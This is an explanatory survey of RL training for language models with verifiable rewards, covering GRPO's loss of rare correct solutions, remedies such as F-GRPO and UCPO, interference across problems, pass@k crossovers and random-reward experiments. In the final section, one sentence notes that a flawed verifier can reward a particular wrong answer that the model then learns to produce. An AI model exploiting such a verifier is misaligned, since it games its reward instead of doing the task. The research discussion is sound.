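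The bandit helped most when each step included problems of varied difficulty. However, when Koyluoglu forced more variety into a fixed batch shape, accuracy rose much less than expected from this pattern, so variety may not be the cause. The bandit also had an advantage of 1.3 points on programming problems and 0.9 to 2.9 points on a smaller model, and its advantage persisted when Koyluoglu extended two of the mathematics configurations to 1,000 steps.

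The gain was in reliability. Averaged over the ten shapes, the model solved 15.1% of held-out problems on all 16 attempts with the bandit and 14.2% with uniform sampling. It solved 75.0% at least once with the bandit and 75.5% with uniform sampling. We would expect this from a method that selects problems with varied rewards, since the bandit took almost none of its problems from the third of the dataset that the untrained model had never solved.

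## Why does training favour common correct answers over rare ones?

When a problem has several correct solutions, GRPO gives them all the same reward. Training still usually strengthens the one that was already most common, while rarer ones fade. A rare solution is often missing from the group of sampled answers, and an update without it tends to make it rarer still.

### Bad luck that goes uncorrected

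Adaptive experiments have a related bias. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that if an experimenter gives more trials to options that have done well so far, each option's average result tends to underestimate its true average.

Three tosses of Robbins's coins, A (50% heads) and B (90% heads), are enough to show how adaptive sampling can bias an average downward. A player tosses each coin once, then gives a third toss to the coin that did better, or to A if they tied. If A lands heads first, it always gets the third toss, which lowers its share of heads from 1 to an expected 0.75. If A lands tails first, it gets the third toss only when B also landed tails, so 90% of the time its share stays at 0. Overall, A's expected share of heads is 0.39 rather than its true value of 0.5, because A always gets another toss after a lucky first result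 but rarely after an unlucky one.

The result holds for the greedy rule, upper-confidence-bound algorithms and Thompson's rule. In simulations, the bias in the best option's estimate soon shrank to zero under an upper-confidence-bound algorithm but persisted under the greedy rule, which can abandon the best option after an unlucky start. The result is consistent with winning options' estimates tending to be too high, as in the Kenyan trial, because Nie and colleagues average over every repetition of an experiment, including those in which the option loses.

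GRPO stores no averages that bad luck could distort, and a reliable verifier accepts a correct solution every time, so a rare solution can only be unlucky by being absent from the group. The same asymmetry still applies, because a solution that appears often gains probability and will appear more often, while an absent one tends to lose probability. Missing a solution in RLVR therefore makes it rarer, whereas the player in the coin example only ends up with a wrong belief about an unchanged coin.

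### The chance that an update misses a rare solution

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) calculates how often a group of rollouts produces an update without containing a particular rare correct solution. Suppose each rollout is correct with probability p and contains the rare solution with probability t. It then contains another correct solution with probability p − t and a wrong answer with probability 1 − p.

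A group of G rollouts misses the rare solution with probability $(1-t)^G$. Some of these groups are inactive, because all their rollouts are correct, with probability $(p-t)^G$, or all are wrong, with probability $(1-p)^G$. Subtracting both cases gives the probability of an active group that misses the rare solution:

$$(1-t)^G-(p-t)^G-(1-p)^G.$$

The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and t = 0.02.

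| Group size G | Active | Contains the rare solution | Active but misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 99% | 15% | 84% |
| 32 | almost 100% | 48% | 52% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

Groups of two rarely contain the rare solution, but half of them are inactive and produce no update. Groups of 256 almost always contain it. Groups of eight have the disadvantages of both sizes, because nearly all of them are active but few contain the rare solution. If the solution is ten times rarer, the chance that a group produces an update without containing it is 98% for groups of eight and 60% for groups of 256.

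These are probabilities per update. With the total number of rollouts fixed at 256, groups of two produce about 61 updates that miss the rare solution, and groups of eight produce 27. Very small groups therefore have an advantage only when the number of training steps is the same.

### How missed solutions lose probability

To see what such an update does, suppose a simplified policy gives each response its own score z and a probability proportional to $e^z$, with no parameters shared between responses. One correct solution has a probability of 0.48, another has 0.02, and 50 different wrong answers have 0.01 each. A group of eight samples contains the common solution four times and four different wrong answers, so each correct sample has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. With a step size of 0.1, the common solution's score rises by 0.4 and the score of each sampled wrong answer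 falls by 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 48.0% | 58.1% |
| Rare correct solution | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| All wrong answers | 50.0% | 40.3% |

The success rate rises from 50% to 60%, yet the rare solution loses almost a fifth of its probability. Its score is unchanged, but probabilities must sum to one, so part of the common solution's gain comes from the rare one. The sampled wrong answers lose only a little probability because each had little to begin with. Plyusov and colleagues derive the general condition for this loss and find that it is most likely on problems with a high success rate.

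Appearing in the group may not be enough to save the rare solution. If it replaces one of the four common rollouts, its score rises by 0.1, but the common solution's score rises by 0.3, and the rare solution still slips to 1.9%. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, describe this effect for two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$. The expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio in one step is

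$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,G\,A^{+}\big(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\big),$$

where η is the step size and $A^+$ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The more common solution pulls further ahead because it appears more often, and it does so faster as the gap grows. The RLVR objective does nothing to counter this, because it depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. A policy that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that uses ten equally often.

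### Why equally likely solutions collapse too

If two correct solutions are equally likely, the expected change is zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses the case without sampling noise, in which the policy follows the exact gradient. It tracks the quantity $v_i=e^{-z_i}$ for each option and shows that

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\frac{r_i-\bar R}{Z},$$

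where $r_i$ is the option's reward, $\bar R$ is the policy's average reward and Z is the sum of all the $e^{z}$. The right-hand side is the same for all correct solutions, so their values of v fall by equal amounts. Solutions with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 can start with v = 2.5 and v = 10, a ratio of 4. Once both have fallen by 1, the ratio is 9/1.5 = 6. Unequal solutions therefore drift apart even without noise, while solutions that start exactly equal stay equal.

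Random sampling breaks ties between equally likely correct solutions. If a group has three correct rollouts and two such solutions, one must appear more often than the other. The update then makes that solution the more likely of the two in the next group.

Lochab and colleagues tested this on a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran 300 training steps from three starting points, with five runs for each. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, it came to dominate in every run, even with starting odds as close as 1.5 to 1.2 to 1. When all three started equal, a single output still came to dominate in every run, but which one was arbitrary, with one output dominating three runs and the others one each. The total probability of a correct answer remained high throughout, so the success rate did not reveal the collapse onto one output.

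Once a solution's probability is far below 1/G, it hardly ever appears in a group of G sampled answers. Updates on other problems can still make it more likely, so calling its loss irreversible is too strong for a language model.

### From a simulation to a language model

Plyusov and colleagues simulated the same process with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The policy started with a 63% chance of a correct answer. One correct response had a probability of about 0.0005, and each of the other correct ones had about 0.00006. They ran the simulation for 1,000 steps with group sizes from 2 to 131,072 and measured how much of the correct responses' original probability remained.

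The total probability of a correct answer rose for every group size. With very small groups, it rose slowly and the policy kept most of the original probability. With intermediate groups, it rose quickly, but the policy concentrated on a small subset of the correct responses. Only the largest group size preserved nearly all the original probability throughout training. At that size, the formula above gives a chance below 0.1% of missing any particular correct response. Which group sizes are harmful depends on how rare the solutions are, so these sizes don't apply to language models.

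A language model also hardly ever repeats an exact response, so the competition must be between types of solution. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether reinforcing one response also reinforces others that use the same method. For each pair of correct responses to a problem, it computed the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. A positive product means that making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH problems, the products were much more positive when the two responses used the same method than when they used different ones. This supports treating methods as the competing options.

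Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several group sizes. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows how much the model's loss rose on 1,263 correct responses that the base model was very unlikely to produce. A higher loss means the trained model gives these responses less probability.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Increase in loss on rare solutions |
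|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| GRPO, G = 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| GRPO, G = 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| GRPO, G = 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| GRPO, G = 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| GRPO, G = 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |
| F-GRPO, G = 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 0.46 |

Groups of eight had the lowest pass@256 and the largest increase in loss, as we would expect if medium-sized groups are the most harmful. However, losing a rare solution to one problem can't by itself lower pass@k on that problem, because pass@k depends only on the total success rate. A fall in pass@256 means the model has become less likely to solve some of the test problems. This could happen because those problems require a method that training has made rarer, but training on some problems can also harm performance on others in other ways, so the pattern is consistent with the theory but doesn't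 confirm it.

### Reducing updates on problems with many successes

F-GRPO, Plyusov and colleagues' remedy in the last row of the table, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1-f)^\gamma$, where f is the fraction of correct rollouts and γ is usually 0.5. A group with one success in eight keeps 94% of its update, while a group with seven keeps 35%. This weakens updates most on problems with many successes, where the theory predicts the greatest loss of rare solutions, but it doesn't distinguish rare solutions from common ones.

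With groups of eight, F-GRPO raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as both GRPO with groups of 32 and the base model. Another language model judged the correct solutions to be more varied on all four benchmarks it examined. Pass@256 rose in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by an average of 3.9 points.

Much of F-GRPO's gain on mathematics seems to come from smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues cut plain GRPO's learning rate by 32%, to match the average reduction under F-GRPO, pass@256 rose to 69.2%, which is 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, the lower learning rate accounted for only 2.0 of the 7.4 points gained, so the choice of which updates to weaken seems to matter more there. Differential smoothing, another method in the same comparison, reached a higher pass@256 on mathematics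 (73.8%) but a lower pass@1 (37.7%).

### Giving rare correct solutions more weight

A more direct remedy is to reinforce a correct rollout more strongly when the policy was less likely to produce it. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranks the rollouts in a group by probability and reduces the reward of correct ones by up to about 25%, with larger reductions for more likely rollouts. In Plyusov and colleagues' comparison, this adjustment raised GRPO's pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.1%. The paper reports that GRPO rarely reinforces low-probability correct solutions, but attributes this to biases in the optimizer rather than to GRPO's loss. Lochab and colleagues instead emphasize how often each solution appears.

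Lochab and colleagues' method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), aims for a policy that uses all correct solutions equally often. Its objective for one problem is

$$\log Z-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q).$$

Here Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution over correct solutions, and u is the uniform distribution over them. The second term penalizes uneven use of correct solutions, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO gives a group's correct rollouts the same total advantage as GRPO, but splits only a share of 1 − τ equally and divides the rest in inverse proportion to each rollout's probability. If a group has two correct rollouts, one nine times as likely as the other, and τ = 0.2, the less likely one gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the total, compared with 50% under GRPO.

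The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, all with groups of eight. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@64.

| Model | GRPO | F-GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 39.1% / 77.4% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 46.7% / 81.2% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 31.8% / 71.6% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

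UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points with little change in pass@1 on the two larger models, though it lowered pass@1 by two points on the smallest. F-GRPO also raised pass@64 in this independent test, but it lowered pass@1 on all three models. Plyusov and colleagues had found no such loss, but they had used pass@1 to choose γ from three values for each setup, which may have made their pass@1 results look better.

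UCPO's correct solutions also shared fewer equations with one another. The average share of equations unique to one solution rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215. This evidence is useful because the probability of an exact response is a poor measure of how rare its method is. A response that uses a common method but unusual wording can have a low probability, and giving it extra weight would preserve variety in wording rather than in reasoning.

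### A proof that less common reasoning disappears

Different methods for the same type of problem often succeed on different examples. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with comparisons of decimal numbers. Reading digits from left to right is enough to see that 3.9 is greater than 3.11. Deciding whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0 requires arithmetic. If the policy usually reads from left to right, training on both kinds of problem can make it stop doing the arithmetic that the second kind needs.

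Bu and colleagues model reasoning as a path through a tree, with a probability for each step. A path is hard if it includes at least one unlikely step, and easy otherwise. They assume that the more likely a valid path is, the more examples it solves. At a fork, the step on the easy path then has a higher probability and a higher average reward than the step towards a hard path, so every update widens the gap between their probabilities. They prove that several training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO without a penalty for drift from the base model, eventually push the probability of every valid hard path below any chosen threshold. The policy then almost never solves examples that require a hard path.

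Larger groups would not prevent this, because the proof uses exact average gradients. But the policy in this model chooses its steps without seeing which example it faces, whereas a real language model reads the whole problem and could learn to do arithmetic only where it is needed. The result also depends on the assumption that rarer paths solve fewer examples, since a rare method that worked more often than the common one could gain probability. Bu and colleagues caution against applying the result directly to large models.

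They also simulated a small tree with one easy valid path and three hard ones.

| Training | Easy valid paths | Hard valid paths | Invalid paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% |
| REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Rejecting paths that are already likely | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% |

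Both remedies doubled the use of hard paths, but about a third of the policy's attempts remained invalid, compared with 2–3% under the standard algorithms.

The drift penalty helps because the best policy under it gives each method a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the method's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two methods with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities from the base model. But if one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%, then with β = 0.1 the ratio of their probabilities shifts in favour of the first by a factor of $e^{3}$, or about 20. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration when the difference in reward is large enough relative to β.

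They also argue that concentration eventually reduces accuracy. They prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and response length, GRPO and two of its variants are very likely to concentrate almost entirely on one strategy per problem. A second result is that good accuracy over varied problems requires a minimum number of usable strategies. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy dropped abruptly late in training for all five standard training methods they tried. They expect some runs to avoid this, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero was still far more accurate after 10,400 steps than at the start.

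### The link to falling entropy

Researchers often track this narrowing by measuring entropy, the average amount of information in the policy's random choices, which is zero if the policy always makes the same choice. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes entropy collapse as a language model's rapid convergence to nearly deterministic output, which hinders further exploration.

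But entropy also falls when training works as intended. Suppose a policy gives two correct solutions a probability of 0.25 each and 50 wrong answers 0.01 each. Its entropy is 4.3 bits. If training removes all the wrong answers and leaves the two solutions equally likely, entropy falls to 1 bit with no loss of variety among correct solutions. If training then removes one of the two solutions, entropy falls by only 1 more bit. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found entropy to be an unreliable guide to performance on most benchmarks.

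The same paper traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits the account that common correct solutions crowd out the others. *CoRPO* (2025) cites related experiments in which training only on correct rollouts reduced diversity, while only penalizing wrong ones improved pass@k for all values of k tested. But penalties alone made training fail in Hu and colleagues' single-problem experiments.

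Adding an entropy bonus to the reward encourages rare correct answers, but it also encourages wrong ones. When every rollout in a group is correct, the update comes entirely from the bonus, which shifts probability towards wrong answers as well as neglected correct ones. In Lochab and colleagues' 20-output test, a larger bonus preserved variety but made wrong answers more likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, their entropy bonus raised pass@64 by 0.6 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.7. With the same base model, Plyusov and colleagues' bonus raised pass@256 by 5.4 points and pass@1 by 0.5, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

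*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature during training delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

Changing the clipping limits in GRPO's objective looks more promising. Under the usual 20% limit on increases, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit because its probability can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so DAPO raises it to 28%. The clipping study found that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, and that adjusting them could prevent entropy collapse and improve pass@k.

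## Can learning some problems cost success on others?

When a common correct solution to a problem crowds out a rare one, the success rate on that problem still rises. But experiments show that an update on one problem can lower the success rate on another, and a simple model of shared strategies shows when this is unavoidable. That model has also been used to argue that training cannot widen the range of problems a language model can solve, but this is one of the model's assumptions.

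### How an update on one problem reaches another

In a textbook bandit, tossing coin A does not affect coin B. That separation disappears when a learner uses the same parameters for different situations. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a learner that practices in one room and then in another. If it uses separate features for each room, practice in the second does not change its performance in the first. DQN, an older algorithm that uses one neural network for both rooms, can overwrite what it learned in the first.

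A language model uses the same parameters for every problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, work out how a small update on response y to problem x changes the log-probability of response y′ to another problem x′:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage of the first response. Huang and colleagues used the same dot product to compare solutions to a single problem. Between problems, rewarding a correct solution to one helps with the other if the product is positive and hurts if it is negative. The product is zero if the two responses depend on separate parameters. Penalizing a wrong answer can also reduce success on another problem whose correct answer uses the same method. Helpful transfer and harmful interference therefore have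 the same source, as *POPE* (2026) points out in discussing interference from easy problems.

Training a model on one problem at a time can greatly reduce its success on others. In *ReSI-Math* (2026), retraining an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one problem raised its success on that problem from 11 of 16 attempts to all 16. Its success on a group of problems it had already mastered fell from 64 of 64 attempts to 23. Accuracy on a separate set of 192 problems fell much less, from 78.1% to 75.0%. Ordinary RLVR mixes many problems in each batch, which probably limits this forgetting because the model keeps practicing the older problems.

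### Lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

GRPO learns nothing from a problem until a rollout solves it. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the policy would respond to every unsolved problem exactly as the base model does. Training would then solve new problems at the same rate as repeated sampling from the base model.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared RL training with drawing the same number of samples from the base model. They used a Llama model and a Qwen model, with 7,500 MATH problems and a harder set of 3,840. On each pass through the data, they sampled 16 rollouts per problem and counted how many problems had been solved at least once. Early on, the model being trained had solved more problems than the base model, which suggests that practice on some problems helped with others. It later fell behind and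 ended with fewer problems solved.

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability 0.002 per sample. A thousand samples then have an 86% chance of including a correct answer. If training on other problems cuts the success rate to 0.0005, that chance falls to 39%, even though the algorithm never sampled a correct answer to this problem during training.

Song and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a loss of variety. They counted how many different final answers each problem had received so far, and training produced fewer than sampling from the base model did. This was also true of unsolved problems, so the policy had narrowed its guesses even where it had never succeeded. Training and base-model sampling left different sets of problems unsolved, which could explain part of the difference on those problems. This does not affect the comparison of how many problems each solved.

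When pass@k falls on mathematics problems, the model may have lost alternative solutions. A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues rules out this explanation because only one sequence of moves, a shortest path, counts as correct for each maze. A small model with about 3 million parameters first learned from example paths, then trained with GRPO on a million mazes. The test used 256 other mazes, so training could change the model's performance on them only through shared parameters.

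GRPO often caused an early drop in pass@k on the test mazes, followed by a recovery. Each maze had only one correct path, so losing alternative solutions can't explain the drop. At the end of training with groups of eight, pass@1 was 72.2% and pass@256 was 73.4%, so the model was close to solving each maze either every time or never. F-GRPO, which weakens updates on problems with many successes, reduced the early drop and reached 83.4% pass@1 and 84.0% pass@256. Its benefit therefore can't come only from protecting alternative solutions to the same problem.

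Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for interference in mathematics training by tracking the average log-probability of correct solutions that the base model had written for other problems. This average fell during training, and larger falls tended to accompany larger declines in pass@128. The evidence is indirect, because the average can also fall when probability shifts from one correct solution to another. If two solutions go from probabilities of 0.25 each to 0.49 and 0.01, the success rate stays at 0.5 but the average log-probability drops sharply.

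### Training as a change in the mix of strategies

The same study gives a clear example of competing strategies in Qwen2.5-Math models, which solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words succeeded more often on the training problems, and training moved the model towards it. On the Minerva test set, however, writing code had worked better before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but its pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

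Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. A policy chooses strategy j with probability $w_j$, and that strategy solves problem x with probability $q_{xj}$. The success rate on a problem is therefore $p_x=\sum_j w_j q_{xj}$. If $f_j$ is the average success rate of strategy j over all problems, training changes the weights to

$$w_j(\tau)=\frac{w_j(0)\,e^{\tau f_j}}{\sum_\ell w_\ell(0)\,e^{\tau f_\ell}},$$

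where τ measures the amount of training. The formula is exact for an idealized algorithm, and in Liu's simulations GRPO stayed close to it. Training rewards a strategy for its average success, however badly it does on particular problems.

Suppose there are ten problems and two strategies. Strategy 1 always solves the first nine problems and always fails on the tenth, and strategy 2 does the reverse. The base model uses both equally often, so its success rate is 0.50 on every problem. Averaged over the ten problems, the success rate is 0.9 for strategy 1 and 0.1 for strategy 2. With τ = 5, training multiplies the ratio of strategy 1's weight to strategy 2's by $e^{5\times 0.8}$, or about 55, so the weights become 0.982 and 0.018.

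| | Tenth problem | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| After training | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Pass@1 improves greatly because training raises the success rate on nine problems and lowers it on only one. But the base model has the higher pass@k from k = 4 onwards, because it needs only a few attempts to try both strategies. The trained policy needs 39 attempts for a 50% chance of solving the tenth problem.

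### When a gain must come with a loss

Liu proves that if each strategy has some problems that only it can solve, then whenever pass@1 rises, the success rate on at least one problem must fall. The weights on the strategies always sum to one, so any change lowers at least one of them, which reduces success on the problems that only that strategy can solve. Liu also proves a version in which other strategies occasionally solve those problems.

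A gain on some problems always requires a loss on others if and only if we can give each problem a positive weight such that every strategy has the same total, where a strategy's total is the sum of its success rates multiplied by the problems' weights. In the example, a weight of 1 for each of the first nine problems and 9 for the tenth gives both strategies a total of 9. Every mixture of the two also has a total of 9, so no mixture can improve on some problems without getting worse on others.

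Learning some problems doesn't have to reduce success on others if one strategy does well on every problem. In Liu's counterexample, each of three strategies is the best at one problem, but the third does well on all of them.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 | Equal mix of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Problem B | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
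| Problem C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Starting from an equal mix, training shifts weight to strategy 3 because it has the highest average success. Success rises slightly on A and B, to 0.96, and reaches 1.00 on C. Whether training lowers success on some problems therefore depends on whether the base model has a general strategy like this one. We can't tell that from the number of strategies alone.

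Using a separate policy for each problem would also prevent the loss of success on other problems. With τ = 5, a policy used only for the tenth problem would shift towards strategy 2 and raise its success rate from 0.50 to 0.993. Liu proves that with exact gradients and very small steps, each problem's success rate would grow at a rate proportional to the variance of its reward, p(1 − p). This variance is never negative, so the success rate would never fall. With ordinary groups of rollouts, an unlucky sample could still lower it temporarily.

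Real language models fall between these two cases. The policy in Liu's model chooses a strategy without looking at the problem, whereas a language model reads the problem first and can learn to write code for some problems and reason in words for others. The Minerva result suggests that it matches strategies to problems imperfectly. How much success training loses on other problems should therefore depend on how accurate this matching is.

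In Liu's model, a developer can limit the losses on some problems by accepting a smaller gain in pass@1. In the ten-problem example, requiring every problem to keep at least half of its original success rate limits pass@1 to 0.70, and the base model then overtakes the trained model at k = 6 instead of k = 4. If no problem's success rate may fall, pass@1 stays at 0.50.

### When the pass@k curves cross

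A loss on some problems does not always allow the base model to overtake the trained one. Let F(u) be the share of problems with a success rate of at most u. The trained model's lead in pass@k is then

$$D(k)=k\int_0^1 (1-u)^{k-1}\,\big[F_{\text{base}}(u)-F_{\text{trained}}(u)\big]\,du.$$

As k grows, the factor $(1-u)^{k-1}$ puts increasing weight on low success rates, so the hardest problems eventually determine which model leads. Liu and Yang (2026) prove in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* that the lead changes at most as many times as the difference in brackets changes sign. In the ten-problem example, the difference changes sign once, so the curves can cross at most once.

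To guarantee a crossing, Liu adds a second condition, that the base model's hardest problem can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's pass@1. Training then lowers the model's success on that problem, and the base model has the higher pass@k once k is large enough.

Without this condition, the outcome can depend on how long training lasts. If strategy 1 instead solves the ninth problem only 10% of the time, the base model's success rate is 0.05 on that problem and 0.50 on the others. Light training that moves the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the tenth problem's rate to 0.30 but raises the ninth's to 0.07, and the trained policy leads at every k. With τ = 5, the tenth problem's rate falls to 0.03, below the base model's lowest rate, and the base model again leads from k = 4.

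Yang gives conditions under which the curves cross at most once. The success rate after training must depend only on the rate before it, and there must be a single break-even rate. Problems on one side of this rate must improve, those on the other side must get worse, and none may move across it. Preserving the order of the problems by difficulty is not enough, although Liu claims it is. If training changes the success rates of three problems from 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.002, 0.05 and 0.9, the order stays the same but the curves cross twice.

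| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| After training | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.95 |

A base model that overtakes the trained model at k = 10 can therefore fall behind again at larger k, so one crossing is not enough to tell which model is ahead there.

Yang also shows that the first of these conditions fails in practice. In one comparison, the base model solved each of two AIME problems on 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one on 105 of 128 attempts and the other on none. The pattern held in each half of the attempts, so chance does not explain the difference. In Liu's model, two problems can be equally difficult for the base model but depend on different strategies, which may explain the result.

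Such differences lower pass@k even when average success stays the same. Two problems that each have a success rate of 0.01 have an average pass@256 of 0.92. If one rate rises to 0.0199 and the other falls to 0.0001, average pass@1 is unchanged but average pass@256 drops to 0.51. The base model can therefore overtake the trained model at large k even if training improves success on most hard problems. In the same comparison, the trained model failed all 128 attempts on 33 of 1,060 problems that the base model had solved at least once. More than half of its responses to those 33 problems repeated a single wrong answer per problem.

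### Does this show that training cannot widen what a model can solve?

Liu concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" and can only move along it. But Liu's model keeps the set of strategies and their success rates fixed, so a problem that no strategy solves at the start remains unsolved however long training continues. The model can't show that training never forms new strategies, because that is one of its assumptions.

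In the ten-problem example, the result changes if practice also improves strategy 1, so that it solves the tenth problem 60% of the time. With the same final weights, the tenth problem's success rate is then 0.61 instead of 0.02. Every problem is above its original rate of 0.50, and the trained policy does better than the original at every k. The theorem is still correct but no longer applies, because strategy 2 is no longer the only strategy that can solve the tenth problem.

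Liu also concludes that removing the crossing eliminates the entire gain in pass@1. This claim is easier to test. Nguyen, La and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most likely response was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@1 in all 12 comparisons. At the largest number of samples tested, it beat the base model in nine of the 12, while GRPO did so in two. The base model might still lead with more samples, but over this range the trade-off was much less strict than the theorem suggests. Real problems may not meet the theorem's conditions, or training may have improved the strategies themselves.

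The choice of training problems also seems to matter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most updates can't raise pass@256, because they come from problems the model already solves fairly often. A problem with a success rate of 1/8 already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 1, so further training on it can change the overall pass@256 only by affecting other problems. They treat any problem with one success in eight rollouts as having reached this point. This criterion is too broad, because a problem with a success rate of 0.005 meets it in 4% of groups, and its pass@256 is only 0.72.

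Experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues still support the main idea. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the drop was larger when the success rate was higher. GRPO would learn nothing from groups where every answer is wrong, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues use rewards of +1 and −1, which can make wrong answers less likely if the algorithm does not subtract that average.

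*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Pass@128 rose after training on hard problems and fell after training on easy ones. But prolonged training on hard problems made the model forget easy ones and lowered pass@1, so training on either kind can reduce success on the other.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. During ordinary training, some of these became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved. A fall in total pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. The source of those gains is less clear, because a model with a 0.0005 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 88% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Training may therefore have strengthened a strategy that the base model already had but used very rarely. Liu's model allows such gains,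 and counting newly solved problems does not distinguish them from gains due to a new strategy.

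## What does a model learn when the reward is random or wrong?

When a model's test score rises during training, the model may have learned something from the reward, or training may only have strengthened habits the base model already had. One way to tell these apart is to train with a reward that contains no information about correctness. In a 2025 study, random rewards raised one model's score on competition mathematics by 21 points. Most other models did not benefit, and the cause is still disputed.

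A verifier measures whether a response is correct, and a random reward is the most extreme way that measurement can fail. A verifier can also misjudge a fixed share of responses, or always accept a particular kind of wrong response, which the model can then learn to produce.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward with less informative ones. The random reward gave each response a 50% chance of earning 1, regardless of content. For another reward, they chose problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded only that answer. The table shows the change in score on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

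| Training rewarded | Change in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | +26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Responses chosen at random | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The OLMo 2 models improved significantly only with correct rewards, and uninformative rewards almost never helped the Llama models. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on the 2025 AIME, which was written after the model's training data cutoff. On that exam, the substitute rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

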